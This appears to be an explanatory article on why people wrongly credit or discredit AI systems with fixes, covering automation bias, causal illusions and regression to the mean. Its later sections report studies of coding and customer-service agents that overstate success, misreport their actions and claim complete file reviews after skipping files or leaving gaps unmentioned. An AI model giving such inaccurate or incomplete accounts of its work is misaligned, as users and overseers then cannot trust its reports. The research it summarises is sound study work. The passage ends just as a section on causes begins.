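# Misplaced credit for AI fixes and cures: why people believe an AI solved a problem, and how to check

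## What it means to credit an AI with a fix

People bring AI systems problems such as a laptop that will not wake, a rash, a program that crashes, or an open research question. When the problem goes away afterwards, people often credit the AI, and sometimes they are right. Misplaced credit is the belief that an AI solved a problem that is still unsolved or that something else solved. People also make the opposite mistake and deny that an AI solved a problem when it did.

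Suppose a home router keeps dropping its connection in the evenings. Its owner asks a chatbot for help, and it suggests that her neighbours' networks are crowding the same radio channel and that she should switch to a different one. She changes the router to channel 11. The router restarts, and two minutes later she is back online. The chatbot then says that the interference is resolved. This is a claimed fix, which is a statement by an AI system or its user that a particular problem is solved.

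Whether the chatbot deserves the credit depends on whether the problem is gone, whether the suggested change removed it, and whether the AI contributed the part that mattered. The returning connection is not enough to establish all three, because any one of them can be false while the other two are true.

Suppose the router had two faults. The chatbot correctly identified the crowded channel, which caused most of the dropped connections, but missed a worn power adapter that caused the rest. The change the AI proposed helped, but on Thursday the connection fails again, so the problem as the owner would describe it is still there. In a case like this, the question about the change has to be whether it removed the part of the problem it addressed. If she stopped looking on Tuesday, she mistook an unsolved problem for a solved one.

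Now suppose the connection stays up for good, but the channel had nothing to do with it. Pressing save restarted the router, and the restart cleared a software fault that had built up over weeks. The AI helped indirectly, since she would not have restarted the router without its advice. But the suggested change did nothing, the explanation was wrong, and she will look for a better channel the next time the router hangs. Her error is a causal illusion, the belief that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated. If the internet provider had repaired a cable down the street during those same two minutes, she would have had the same illusion, but the AI would have contributed nothing.

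In another version, the channel did cause the trouble and changing it fixed the problem, but the owner had already worked that out. She had noticed that the trouble began the week new tenants moved in next door, had read about channels in the manual, and asked the chatbot only for reassurance. Or the chatbot made eleven suggestions, and she knew which one to try because she had noticed the timing. In both cases she is wrong about who solved the problem, because she credits the chatbot with her own diagnosis. This matters little for a router, but when someone announces that an AI has solved an open research problem, the dispute can be entirely about who solved it.

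People can just as easily fail to credit an AI with a fix that worked. If the channel change solved the problem but the connection drops once on Friday because of provider maintenance, she may decide the advice was worthless, switch back, and have the old problem again.

### Reliance, trust and automation bias

Research on how people use automated help is much older than chatbots and supplied most of the vocabulary. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how human operators use automation and distinguished misuse (over-reliance) from disuse (neglecting automation or using it too little). Research on AI advice has since tied the two failures to whether the advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" to mean accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and "under-reliance" to mean rejecting it when it is right.

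Both words describe what a person does with the output. Misplaced credit is a belief about what happened, and it can occur without over-reliance. The owner who had diagnosed the crowded channel herself was right to accept the chatbot's correct advice, but she then gave the chatbot credit for her own work.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a stricter scheme, based on what the person had decided before seeing the advice. A person over-relies on the AI only if she was right, received wrong advice and changed her mind. If she was wrong, received right advice and changed her mind, she relied on it correctly. The scheme doesn't classify cases where she and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether she relied on the advice. The same problem arises when an AI gets credit for fixing a router, because a user who was already about to change the channel ends up with the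 same setting as one who had never heard of channels. Experimenters get round this by recording the first decision before they show the advice, but few people with a broken router do so.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two simpler measures. "Switch fraction" is how often people change their initial answer to the AI's, and "weight of advice" is how far they shift towards it on a continuous scale. Neither measure, on its own, shows whether people were right to change their answers.

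Crediting an AI with a fix is different from trusting it. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as an attitude: the expectation that another party, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They connect trust to reliance, which is a behaviour, through a model from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action only as far as circumstances permit. An operator can therefore trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because the effort outweighs the benefit.

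People also rely on things they do not especially trust. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on a simulated flying task, Skitka had undergraduates work with a monitoring aid that gave correct directions 94% of the time. The students later underestimated that figure at about 82%, and they knew that their gauges were always accurate. Yet on the six occasions when the aid's directions contradicted the other instruments, they followed the aid 3.92 times on average. They were taking part for course credit, and the rate probably does not apply far beyond this experiment. But a user who says they distrust chatbots may still accept a chatbot's mistakes.

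Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. They also use "resolution" for how finely trust follows differences in capability. Resolution is arguably harder to get right with a chatbot, because it writes just as fluently when guessing about an intermittent fault it can't observe as when giving the address of a router's settings page.

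Automation bias is narrower than over-reliance. It is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion instead of weighing other available evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats contrary evidence within reach as part of the concept. Suppose the router keeps a log that records the provider's signal vanishing at every failure. An owner who accepts the chatbot's explanation about radio channels without opening the log shows what the paper calls weak automation bias. An owner who reads the log and still follows the chatbot shows the strong form. If the router has no log or warning light, an owner who accepts the wrong diagnosis is over-relying on the AI, but she is not biased in this sense, because she had nothing to weigh against it. The paper also excludes operators whose workload makes checking unreasonable. This seems right,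 because a support worker with ten seconds per ticket fails to check because of understaffing, not bias.

The bias produces two kinds of error, as Skitka defines them. People make a commission error when they follow an automated directive without verifying it or despite contrary evidence. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it. Omission errors are easy to forget when discussing fixes. For example, a user asks an AI whether anything else is wrong with her router, the AI lists nothing, and she never checks the faulty power adapter.

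Researchers disagree about whether the bias comes from saving the effort of looking or from overtrust, a belief that the machine has better judgment. The evidence that Jovchevski and colleagues review does not clearly support either explanation. Skitka's group found only a weak link between believing that computers are superior and making commission errors, although in their earlier work, where the contrary data were easy to see, such beliefs strongly predicted compliance. The cause matters because putting the router's log on the same screen as the chat would help an owner who had not bothered to look, but would do little for one who had looked and still deferred to the AI.

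Under-reliance gets less attention than it should. Jovchevski and colleagues note that, among the studies they reviewed that explain automation bias by overtrust, only one mentions the opposite tendency. In that study, Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms. Designers set alarms without considering how rare the real danger is, so false alarms become frequent and operators start ignoring them. More recent research describes "algorithm aversion", in which people discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make errors, even when it outperforms human judgment. Rejecting a fallible aid can lower overall accuracy. In Skitka's experiment, students with such an aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without one, even though the aided group missed far more of the events that the aid failed to flag.

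### Why a fix is harder to judge than an answer

To call something over-reliance or under-reliance, somebody has to know whether the AI was right. In an experiment, the experimenter knows. Users can often check a factual answer themselves. If a chatbot gives them a router's default password, for example, they can compare it with the label on the underside of the router. With a fix, they have no similar reference to tell them whether the AI's suggestion was what solved the problem.

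The claim of a fix comes before the result. When the chat ended, the router had been running for two minutes, and the owner's complaint was about evenings. She could judge whether the advice sounded sensible, but not yet whether it worked, and she may stop checking before she has enough evidence to tell.

Problems also recur, and an intermittent one is absent most of the time. Suppose a router used to fail on three evenings in ten, in no particular pattern. Even if the change a chatbot suggested did nothing, the next evening has a 70% chance of being trouble-free, and four trouble-free evenings in a row have a 24% chance. The chance falls to about 4% for nine evenings in a row, but few people wait that long before crediting the chatbot with the fix.

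The biggest difficulty is that nobody sees what would have happened without the fix. The router's owner cannot replay Tuesday evening on the old channel. Researchers deal with this by finding a control group, comparable cases that did not get the fix. An individual usually has to imagine the comparison, and may do so with a bias. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read a story in which a person and an AI system both contributed to a bad outcome. They rated the AI as more of a cause than its user. They also rated the outcome as less likely to have happened without the AI (16.1 on average) than without the person (38.3). One proposed explanation is that the AI acted closer in time to the outcome.

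That experiment was about blame, and another possible explanation for its result, that the AI had broken a moral norm, has no obvious counterpart when an AI helps. So it does not show that people assign credit in the same lopsided way. But if people judge by closeness in time, a chatbot is very well placed to get credit. People consult it when they are stuck, often after an hour of trying other things, so its suggestion is the last event before the connection comes back.

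### When the AI does the work itself

The router's owner pressed the buttons, but AI systems increasingly carry out the steps themselves. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. A software developer might ask a coding agent to find out why a program cannot read its database. The agent plans an approach, opens and edits files, runs commands, reads the output and tries again, sometimes over several sessions. At the end it writes an account of the work.

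That account is often all the user reads. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action an agent takes. They hand over a task, do something else, and return to a report, which they use to decide what to review and what to accept. Other agents can depend on the report too, because an agent that resumes the job in a new session has to work from the record of what came before.

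This adds a step to judging the fix. The chatbot's user knew that the channel had changed because she changed it, whereas the agent's user has a few paragraphs written by the same system whose work is in question. Those paragraphs may contain an overclaim, which is a report of work or success that the agent's own records contradict. Even a report that is accurate about every edit and command can leave open whether the fault is gone and whether the edits removed it. In one exchange that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent did change the code and reported that the change ensured the missing database tables would exist, but the developer restarted the server and got the same errors.

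## Would the problem have gone away anyway?

If the developer's errors had stopped after the restart, it would have been harder to tell whether the agent's repair had stopped them. Colds, back pain and intermittent crashes often go away by themselves, so judging a fix depends on knowing how often the problem goes away without it.

Psychologists who study these judgments use a simple measure called contingency, or ΔP ("delta P"):

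ΔP = P(recovery | treated) − P(recovery | untreated)

Here P(recovery | treated) is the proportion of treated cases that recovered, and P(recovery | untreated) is the proportion of untreated cases that recovered. A positive ΔP suggests that the treatment helps, a negative one suggests that it hinders recovery, and zero gives no reason to think it does either. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) describes ΔP as the widely accepted standard for checking people's estimates of cause and effect.

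For example, Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019), in *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, showed students the records of 48 imaginary patients:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 27 | 9 |
| Did not take the drug | 9 | 3 |

Of the 36 patients who took the drug, 27 recovered (75%). Of the 12 who did not take it, 9 recovered (also 75%). ΔP is zero, so the drug did nothing. But someone thinking back over the records may mostly remember the 27 people who took the drug and got better.

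ΔP reflects a treatment's effect only if the treated and untreated cases were otherwise alike. Suppose people ask a chatbot only about router faults that have lasted an hour. The easy faults have cleared by then, so the chatbot gets the harder ones, and comparing them with all other faults could make good advice look useless. The share of cases that recover anyway also limits how high ΔP can be. If 70% of faults clear without help, even advice that always works has a ΔP of only 0.3.

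People often don't know how frequently a problem goes away without the fix. For example, someone who changes her router's radio channel every time the connection drops never sees whether it would have come back by itself.

### What makes a useless treatment look effective

Causal illusions are easy to produce in a laboratory. In the usual experiment, researchers ask people to imagine that they are doctors testing a new drug. The participants see patients one at a time, learn whether each one took the drug and whether each one recovered, and then rate the drug's effectiveness, typically from 0 to 100. The researchers make the recovery rate the same with and without the drug (ΔP = 0), so the correct rating is 0, but the average rating is usually well above that.

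Ratings rise when recovery is frequent and when treatment is frequent. *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect* (Shankar, Byrom and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects in the same 85 people. In one session, half the patients took the drug. The average rating was 43.7 when 80% of patients recovered, whether or not they took the drug, and 18.6 when 20% did. In the other session, half the patients recovered, and the researchers varied how many took the drug. The average rating was 43.5 when 80% took it and 31.3 when 20% did.

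When recovery or treatment is frequent, more patients take the drug and get better. Out of 40 patients, 16 did so in each condition with a high rating and 4 in each condition with a low rating. But people cannot simply have been counting these patients, or the two low ratings would have been closer together. The effect of frequent treatment is also less dependable. It did not show up clearly among participants who encountered it in their second session, at least three days after the first, but it appeared again when Shankar and colleagues tested 97 other people.

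A scale that starts at 0 probably exaggerates the illusion, because when the right answer is 0 people can only err upwards. Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey (2019) avoided this in the second experiment of *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* by using a scale from −100 (the drug makes recovery worse) to +100 (it improves recovery). They also replaced "recovered" and "not recovered" with degrees of improvement, which is closer to how a bad back or a slow computer gets better. Although the drug still had no effect, participants rated it 33.6 on average when most patients improved a lot, and 16.5 when most improved only a little.

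Both conditions are common in ordinary life. Matute and colleagues give the example of back pain, which often eases by itself, and many Americans see alternative practitioners for it. People also use a treatment more when it has few drawbacks. Chow and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants gave a drug more often if it had no side effects, and those who used it more also thought it worked better. A chatbot's suggestions are usually quick and free to try, so people will probably try many of them on problems that were about to clear up. There is also some evidence that the laboratory task reflects everyday thinking. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* (2024) reports that people who show stronger illusions in the task tend to hold more superstitious and pseudoscientific beliefs.

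### Why more experience may not help

Barberia and colleagues tested whether the illusion wears off as people see more cases. They had 75 students rate the drug after seeing 48 patients and another 75 rate it after seeing 288, always in the proportions shown in the table above, and the two groups gave similar ratings. The Rescorla-Wagner model, a well-known theory of learning, predicts that the illusion will wear off. Each new case should correct the expectation from earlier cases, until the learned link between drug and recovery matches the real one.

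The students who saw all 288 patients before answering rated the drug 55.3 on average. They also estimated how many of 100 new patients would recover. The correct answer was 75 with or without the drug. Their average estimate was close for patients who took the drug, at 72, but much too low for those who didn't, at 58.

These estimates are a reason for some caution about effectiveness ratings in general. A student who expects 72 recoveries with the drug and 58 without it believes in a ΔP of 0.14, far below a rating of 55 out of 100. Some students may have understood "effective" to mean that most people who took the drug got better, which was true. The students still saw a difference in recovery where there was none, but the ratings probably make this illusion look bigger than it is.

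The students who gave their first rating after 48 patients then saw the other 240, answering the same questions after every 48. Their final rating averaged 43.8, compared with 55.3 for students who answered only once. Barberia and colleagues suggest that the repeated questions made students pay attention to the untreated patients. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (2024) describes how training that encourages the same habit can also weaken the illusion.

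People in these experiments may not be making a mistake. Lovibond and colleagues have argued that participants may think the untreated patients differed from the treated ones, for example by having stronger immune systems. In that case, the untreated patients' recoveries are weak evidence of what would have happened to the treated patients without the drug, and 0 is not the only reasonable rating.

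Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025), in *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, tested this idea with a headache drug. They told half of the 260 participants that a coin toss decided who got the drug, and showed them the toss for every patient. This should have removed any reason to think the two groups differed, but the average rating was 54.5 with the coin and 52.5 without it. In a second experiment, they also explained the purpose of random assignment and turned away anyone who could not answer a question about it, but the ratings still did not fall.

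Most participants said that the untreated patients had recovered because headaches pass. But when Barreiro and colleagues asked why the treated patients had recovered, 58% of participants in the first experiment credited the drug together with whatever had cured the untreated patients. Only 24% said that the same cause was enough to explain both. Some people may have believed that natural recovery made the drug work better, which the experiment could not rule out. Even so, three quarters of patients recovered in both groups, so the drug was not needed to explain the recoveries.

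### Physicians and a mistaken AI

None of these experiments involved AI, and most of the participants had no medical training. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave a similar task to people recruited online who said they worked as doctors. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease and could treat them with a drug still under development. The researchers said that an AI had classified the patients by sensitivity to the drug, with 30 labelled "highly sensitive" and 30 "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and found out immediately whether the patient had recovered.

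The labels were wrong because the drug had the same effect on both groups. In Experiment 1, which had 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The difference (ΔP) was 0.5, so the correct effectiveness rating was 50 out of 100. In Experiment 2, which had 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| Experiment and AI label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
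|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1, "lowly sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2, "lowly sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In Experiment 1, the physicians were right that the drug worked but believed it worked better for the patients the AI had picked out. As a result, on average about ten fewer of the "lowly sensitive" patients got the drug, which means about five fewer recoveries among 30 patients.

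In Experiment 2 the physicians also credited a drug that did nothing. The average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and about 16 of those 23 recovered. Of the 7 patients who went without the drug, about 5 recovered. Roughly 70% of patients recovered either way, but the physician saw about three times as many recoveries with the drug as without it.

That imbalance can't be the whole explanation, though. The average physician treated only 11 of the "lowly sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated. About 8 of the treated patients recovered, as did about 13 of the untreated ones. Although most of the recoveries in this group happened without the drug, the physicians still rated it 47.2 out of 100.

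In both experiments, 70% of treated patients recovered. The recovery rate of untreated patients was 20% in Experiment 1 and 70% in Experiment 2, so the drug was useful in the first and useless in the second. Yet its average ratings were only two to four points lower in Experiment 2. The physicians seem to have judged the drug mainly by what happened to the people who took it. This comparison is rough, because different physicians took part in each experiment, and some of them may have taken "effective" to mean that most treated patients recovered.

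A careful physician who saw only these patients could not have ruled out a small benefit from the drug, but she had good grounds to doubt a large one. If each patient's recovery was a matter of chance, the difference in recovery rates between the 23 treated and 7 untreated "highly sensitive" patients could easily have been off by 20 percentage points, and occasionally by 40. Over all 60 patients, with about 34 treated and 26 untreated, an error of more than about 24 points would have been unusual. She would have had stronger grounds for doubt if she had treated fewer of the "highly sensitive" patients, because the 7 she left untreated were her only evidence of how that group did without the drug.

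Vinas and colleagues think confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, may be part of the reason. A physician who believes the label gives the drug to the patients it is supposed to help, sees many of them recover, and so has more reason to believe the label. *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior* (2015) reports that information people receive about a drug beforehand can create an illusion by changing how they use it. In Experiment 2, the physicians who gave the drug more often also rated it as more effective, but this correlation cannot show which came first.

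A chatbot can start the same cycle. If it tells the router's owner that crowded channels are causing her dropped connections, she has a reason to change the channel every time instead of waiting to see whether the connection comes back on its own.

### Did it matter that the labels came from an AI?

The experiments with physicians do not show that attributing the labels to an AI caused the difference in ratings. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, had already run nearly the same task with 99 internet users and 170 psychology students without attributing the labels to an AI, and the results were similar. Participants rated the drug as more effective for patients with the more promising label, whether it worked or did nothing.

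The earlier experiments also varied the budget for buying the drug. Internet users given a large budget treated the two groups of patients about equally often, so they could have seen that the drug worked equally well in both. They still rated it as more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients. A label can therefore influence what people believe about a treatment even when it hardly changes whom they treat.

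Vinas and colleagues did not give any physicians the same labels from a different source, such as a senior colleague or a printed protocol, so their study cannot show whether an AI's label has more influence than any other. They expected physicians who liked AI, or who thought this AI was reliable, to follow its labels more closely, but in Experiment 1 neither attitude predicted how the physicians treated their patients. A sample of 105 could miss a weak relationship, but there is no sign here that enthusiasm for AI made the physicians follow its labels.

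The physicians may also have had good reasons to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease, because the researchers had invented it. Doctors learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to, and nobody had told these doctors whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues accept that following it could have been sensible under those conditions, but argue that the physicians' opinion of the drug, at least, should have reflected the recoveries they had seen.

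The reply seems right. A physician can follow a protocol she has no means of checking and still notice that most of her untreated patients got better. But the experiment removed nearly everything that doctors normally use to catch a mistake, such as the patient's history and the course of the disease. It shows that medical training does not protect people from this illusion, but it can't be used to estimate how often doctors fall for it at work.

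### People ask for help when things are worst

The physicians had some untreated patients for comparison, but someone with one bad back or one faulty router usually has no untreated case to compare. Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute (2020) point out in *When Success Is Not Enough* that patients can generally compare only how they were before a treatment with how they are during it. Another problem with this comparison is that people rarely start a treatment on an average day.

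Suppose a woman scores her back pain each week from 0 to 10. Her average is 5, but some weeks are better and some are worse. One week the pain reaches 8, so she asks a chatbot for help, and it suggests a stretch. Suppose also that her scores in neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.5, which means that on average half of any departure from her usual level carries over to the next week. The score to expect next week is then:

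5 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 6.5

So she can expect to improve by 1.5 points through regression to the mean, even if the stretch does nothing. An unusually bad week often has a temporary cause, such as a long drive or poor sleep, on top of whatever is wrong with her back, and that cause is unlikely to recur. If the correlation drops to 0.25 after two weeks, her expected score at that point is 5.75.

The 6.5 is an average, so her actual score could be higher or lower. If her scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, she has about a four in five chance of feeling better next week than she does now. A chatbot that gave useless advice to everyone in her position would therefore still have many satisfied users.

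Regression to the mean works in the other direction too. After a good week with a score of 2, her expected score is 3.5, so a stretch that had no effect would appear to make the pain worse. But hardly anyone asks for help with back pain in a good week, so the errors don't cancel out. Her long-run average is still 5, so regression doesn't mean her back has healed. Regression also differs from a placebo effect, in which expecting relief changes how a patient feels.

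It can be hard to tell regression from a real effect. Blanco and colleagues asked people to imagine having a disease that caused headaches, and showed them a diary of 20 days before they started a drug and 20 days on it. In one version, the drug was designed to work, and the headaches fell from 14 days to 8. But a real patient's diary could look the same with a useless drug, if she usually has headaches on 8 days out of 20 and started taking it after an unusually bad spell with 14. To tell the difference, she would need records from before the bad spell, or a control group of people who had an equally bad spell and did not take the drug.

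A software team has the same problem if it asks an AI agent to repair a program after the worst week of crashes in a year. The following week will probably have fewer crashes even if the agent fixed nothing.

The experiment's main purpose was to study the opposite mistake, giving too little credit to a treatment that works. In another version of the diary, the headaches fell from 8 days to 2. The drug prevented 6 days of headaches in both versions, but people rated it less effective when the headaches had been more frequent, and they were more inclined to try something else. A later experiment in the same paper suggests that they were judging by proportion. A drop from 14 days to 8 is 43%, while a drop from 8 to 2 is 75%. Judging by proportion is a reasonable way to compare drugs, but it can lead a patient who still has headaches on 8 days out of 20 to give up on a drug that is helping her.

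Misplaced credit can also make it harder to recognise a treatment that works. Chow and colleagues describe an experiment by Yarritu, Matute and Luque in which people who had come to believe strongly in a useless treatment then struggled to learn that a different one was effective.

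## Checking an AI agent's report that the work is done

In the database case from Yang and colleagues, the agent announced a repair, but the same errors came back. The agent had added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the missing tables. When the developer challenged the report, the agent rechecked the routine and found that it discarded any chunk of database commands that began with a comment. Every chunk began with a comment, so the routine ran without creating any tables.

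An agent normally leaves a log of the files it opened, the commands it ran and the output it got back, so anyone can check its report against the log without a control group. This can show whether the agent did what it reported. If it didn't, there may be no fix to credit. If it did, the problem might still have gone away anyway, which the log can't settle.

### Four ways a report can be wrong

Yang and colleagues took their cases from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. They looked for claims that a user challenged and the agent then admitted were wrong or unsupported. For 339 of these claims, the records showed what was wrong, and the researchers sorted those claims into four categories. The categories' shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong in two.

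In 13.3% of the claims, the agent misreported something it had observed or done. One agent added four task files to a folder that already held six and reported 14 pending tasks, when there were ten. Another ran a tool that checks code for errors, kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked", and reported "All clean." The line it kept showed that the tool had checked 236 files. The tool can print that line even when it finds errors, and a later check did find one.

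Another 8.3% involved real evidence about the wrong thing. One agent uploaded a fix and told the user that it was already in a pull request (a set of proposed changes that a project reviews before merging). The project had merged that pull request more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. Another agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the old version, which was still running.

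Overstated success was by far the largest category, with 69.3% of the claims. Sometimes the agent had left out part of the job, or its change failed under conditions it had promised the change would handle. For example, one agent raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. But the page still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default never applied. In other cases the agent treated a smaller success as proof of a bigger one. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was supposed to work with. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung when the user tried it in the real program.

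Faulty technical explanations made up the remaining category, at 12.4%. One agent, working on an app that played no sound, announced that a particular audio component produced a silent stream. That was possible, but the agent had done nothing to rule out the other components. Bypassing a whole group of components later worked, but that didn't show which one was at fault. The router's owner made the same mistake when she credited the new channel rather than the restart.

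These shares describe claims that users noticed and may not hold for those that nobody noticed. A user is likely to find out that a program still crashes, but may never learn that the explanation for the crash was wrong. Overstated success could therefore make up less than 69.3% of the total.

Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more conversation turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.6 minutes, because a few long cases raised the averages. In the slowest tenth of cases, the agent's time exceeded half an hour. These times exclude the periods when users read the replies, tested the software and wrote back, so users probably spent longer than the figures show.

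Yang and colleagues labelled 40.3% of users' messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 17.9% in other sessions. The figure was still 30.7% after they removed the first complaints. Some of this dissatisfaction was surely about the broken software, and would have arisen even if the agent had described the software accurately.

### How often reports are wrong

To estimate how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues randomly sampled another 435 reports, whether or not a user had objected. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%), and 100 of those 162 contained two or more.

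A miscounted list of tasks was enough to put a report in this group, even if all the work was good, so 37% is not the share of fixes that failed. The researchers also left a claim undecided when they could not settle it from the records, so they may have missed some false claims. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, mostly early adopters working on public projects, so agents inside companies could do better or worse.

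Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied a much larger dataset of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or pushed back. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported the state of its own work, typically by announcing success too early. The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it can't be compared with the 37.24%. It also excludes false reports that developers believed or worked around without objecting.

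Misreporting made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026. Complaints of all kinds became less frequent over the same period, so misreporting may also have declined, but more slowly than other faults. When Tang and colleagues looked separately at agents built into code editors and agents run from a command line, neither group showed a statistically significant rise. Their study and the one by Yang and colleagues are not independent, because Yang's group found its disputed claims by going through episodes that Tang's group had already labelled.

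Both studies depend on people or language models reading conversations. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with firmer evidence, the state of a database after the agent finished. Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customers who want to change a flight, return a purchase or repair a phone connection. A program then checks whether the final database is correct. For example, an agent might tell a customer it has refunded $686 to her card when the database contains no refund.

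Of 9,876 attempts, 1,730 failed. The agent claimed success in its last message in 36% of the failures. In 44%, it handed the customer over to a person or admitted that it had not finished, and the rest were unclear. If every successful attempt ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all claims of success were false. Customers in this test would usually have been right to believe the agent, but they could not have identified the false claims from the message alone.

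Agents claimed success in nearly half of the failed airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of the failed telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check whether the phone worked. This may have kept false claims down, but telecom was the only set of tasks with such a check, it had only 15 false claims, and it differed from the other sets in more ways than this.

Advani also studied AppWorld, in which agents do chores in simulated email, shopping and music apps and record "success" or "fail" at the end. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed attempts with a recorded status. But this figure comes from models of the GPT-4o generation, which are long out of date, and it leaves out two types of agent that recorded "success" every time they finished.

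### Claims to have read everything

Software repairs can fail in many ways, so it is often hard to say what the agent should have noticed. OverclaimBench, a test by Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, checks something simpler, namely whether the agent opened the files it was asked to review.

The test has five tasks: turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vetting a set of mathematical proofs, and looking for problems in each of three code projects. All the files fit within the amount of text each model can handle at once, so the agents could have read everything. The instructions ask the agents to explain how they scoped the review.

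Smyth and colleagues measured coverage from the logs. They counted a file as touched if a command or search showed the agent at least one line that appears in no other file. Seeing only the file's name did not count. This standard is very generous, since a 500-line file would count as touched even if the agent saw just one line of it. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines.

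The researchers tested twelve models, 20 times on each task. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. A language model compared each final report with the list of files the agent had touched. The researchers also planted defects in the files and recorded how many the agents failed to report.

| Coverage and report | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
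|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The agents skipped at least one file in 774 runs. Smyth and colleagues call 80.4% of those runs misleading, a figure that combines two kinds of report. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have completed the review. In another 27.5%, it didn't mention the gap. Leaving out the gap is a lesser fault, because the report may contain no false sentence, but it still matters here. The agents had been asked about the scope of the review, so a reader would take silence to mean that nothing was missing.

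Counting omissions as well as false claims changes how the models compare. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model, but left the gap out in 65.9%. Someone who looked only at false claims would trust its reports far more than they deserve. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the rest.

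Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The difference came from what the agents had read, not from the claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to spot it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but their readers knew the remaining files still needed checking.

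Only 366 runs touched every file, so even if all of them ended with a claim of a complete review, more than half of such claims in this test were false, compared with about 7% in the customer-service test. The difference is partly due to the tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files, with the evidence for each defect spread out, because simpler collections did not reliably produce false claims. Their figures apply to long and tedious reviews, and an agent asked to read three short files would probably do much better.

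Another 1,200 runs of six of the models either required or prohibited subagents, which are additional agents that take on part of a job and report back to the first. Requiring subagents generally led to more complete reviews. When a review was still incomplete, though, the final report left out the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

AI companies have started to test for this behaviour and describe it in their system cards, which document a new model's tests and known problems. According to Smyth and colleagues, the cards for Anthropic's Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and Anthropic acknowledges in the Claude Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. Anthropic reports a related weakness in the later Mythos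 5.1, which is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often lies when instructed to. This finding does not show how often Mythos 5.1 reports unfinished work as finished without being told to.

These studies measured what agents wrote, but not how many users believed it. The users in the disputed cases had stopped believing the agent by the time they complained, and OverclaimBench had no users. The 37% and 80% figures therefore don't show how many developers come away with a false belief.

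### Why agents overclaim

A report can be an overclaim whatever the agent's intent. The agent may have lied in some sense, lost track of what it had done, or never checked. Researchers have proposed several causes, but there is less evidence for these causes than for overclaiming itself.

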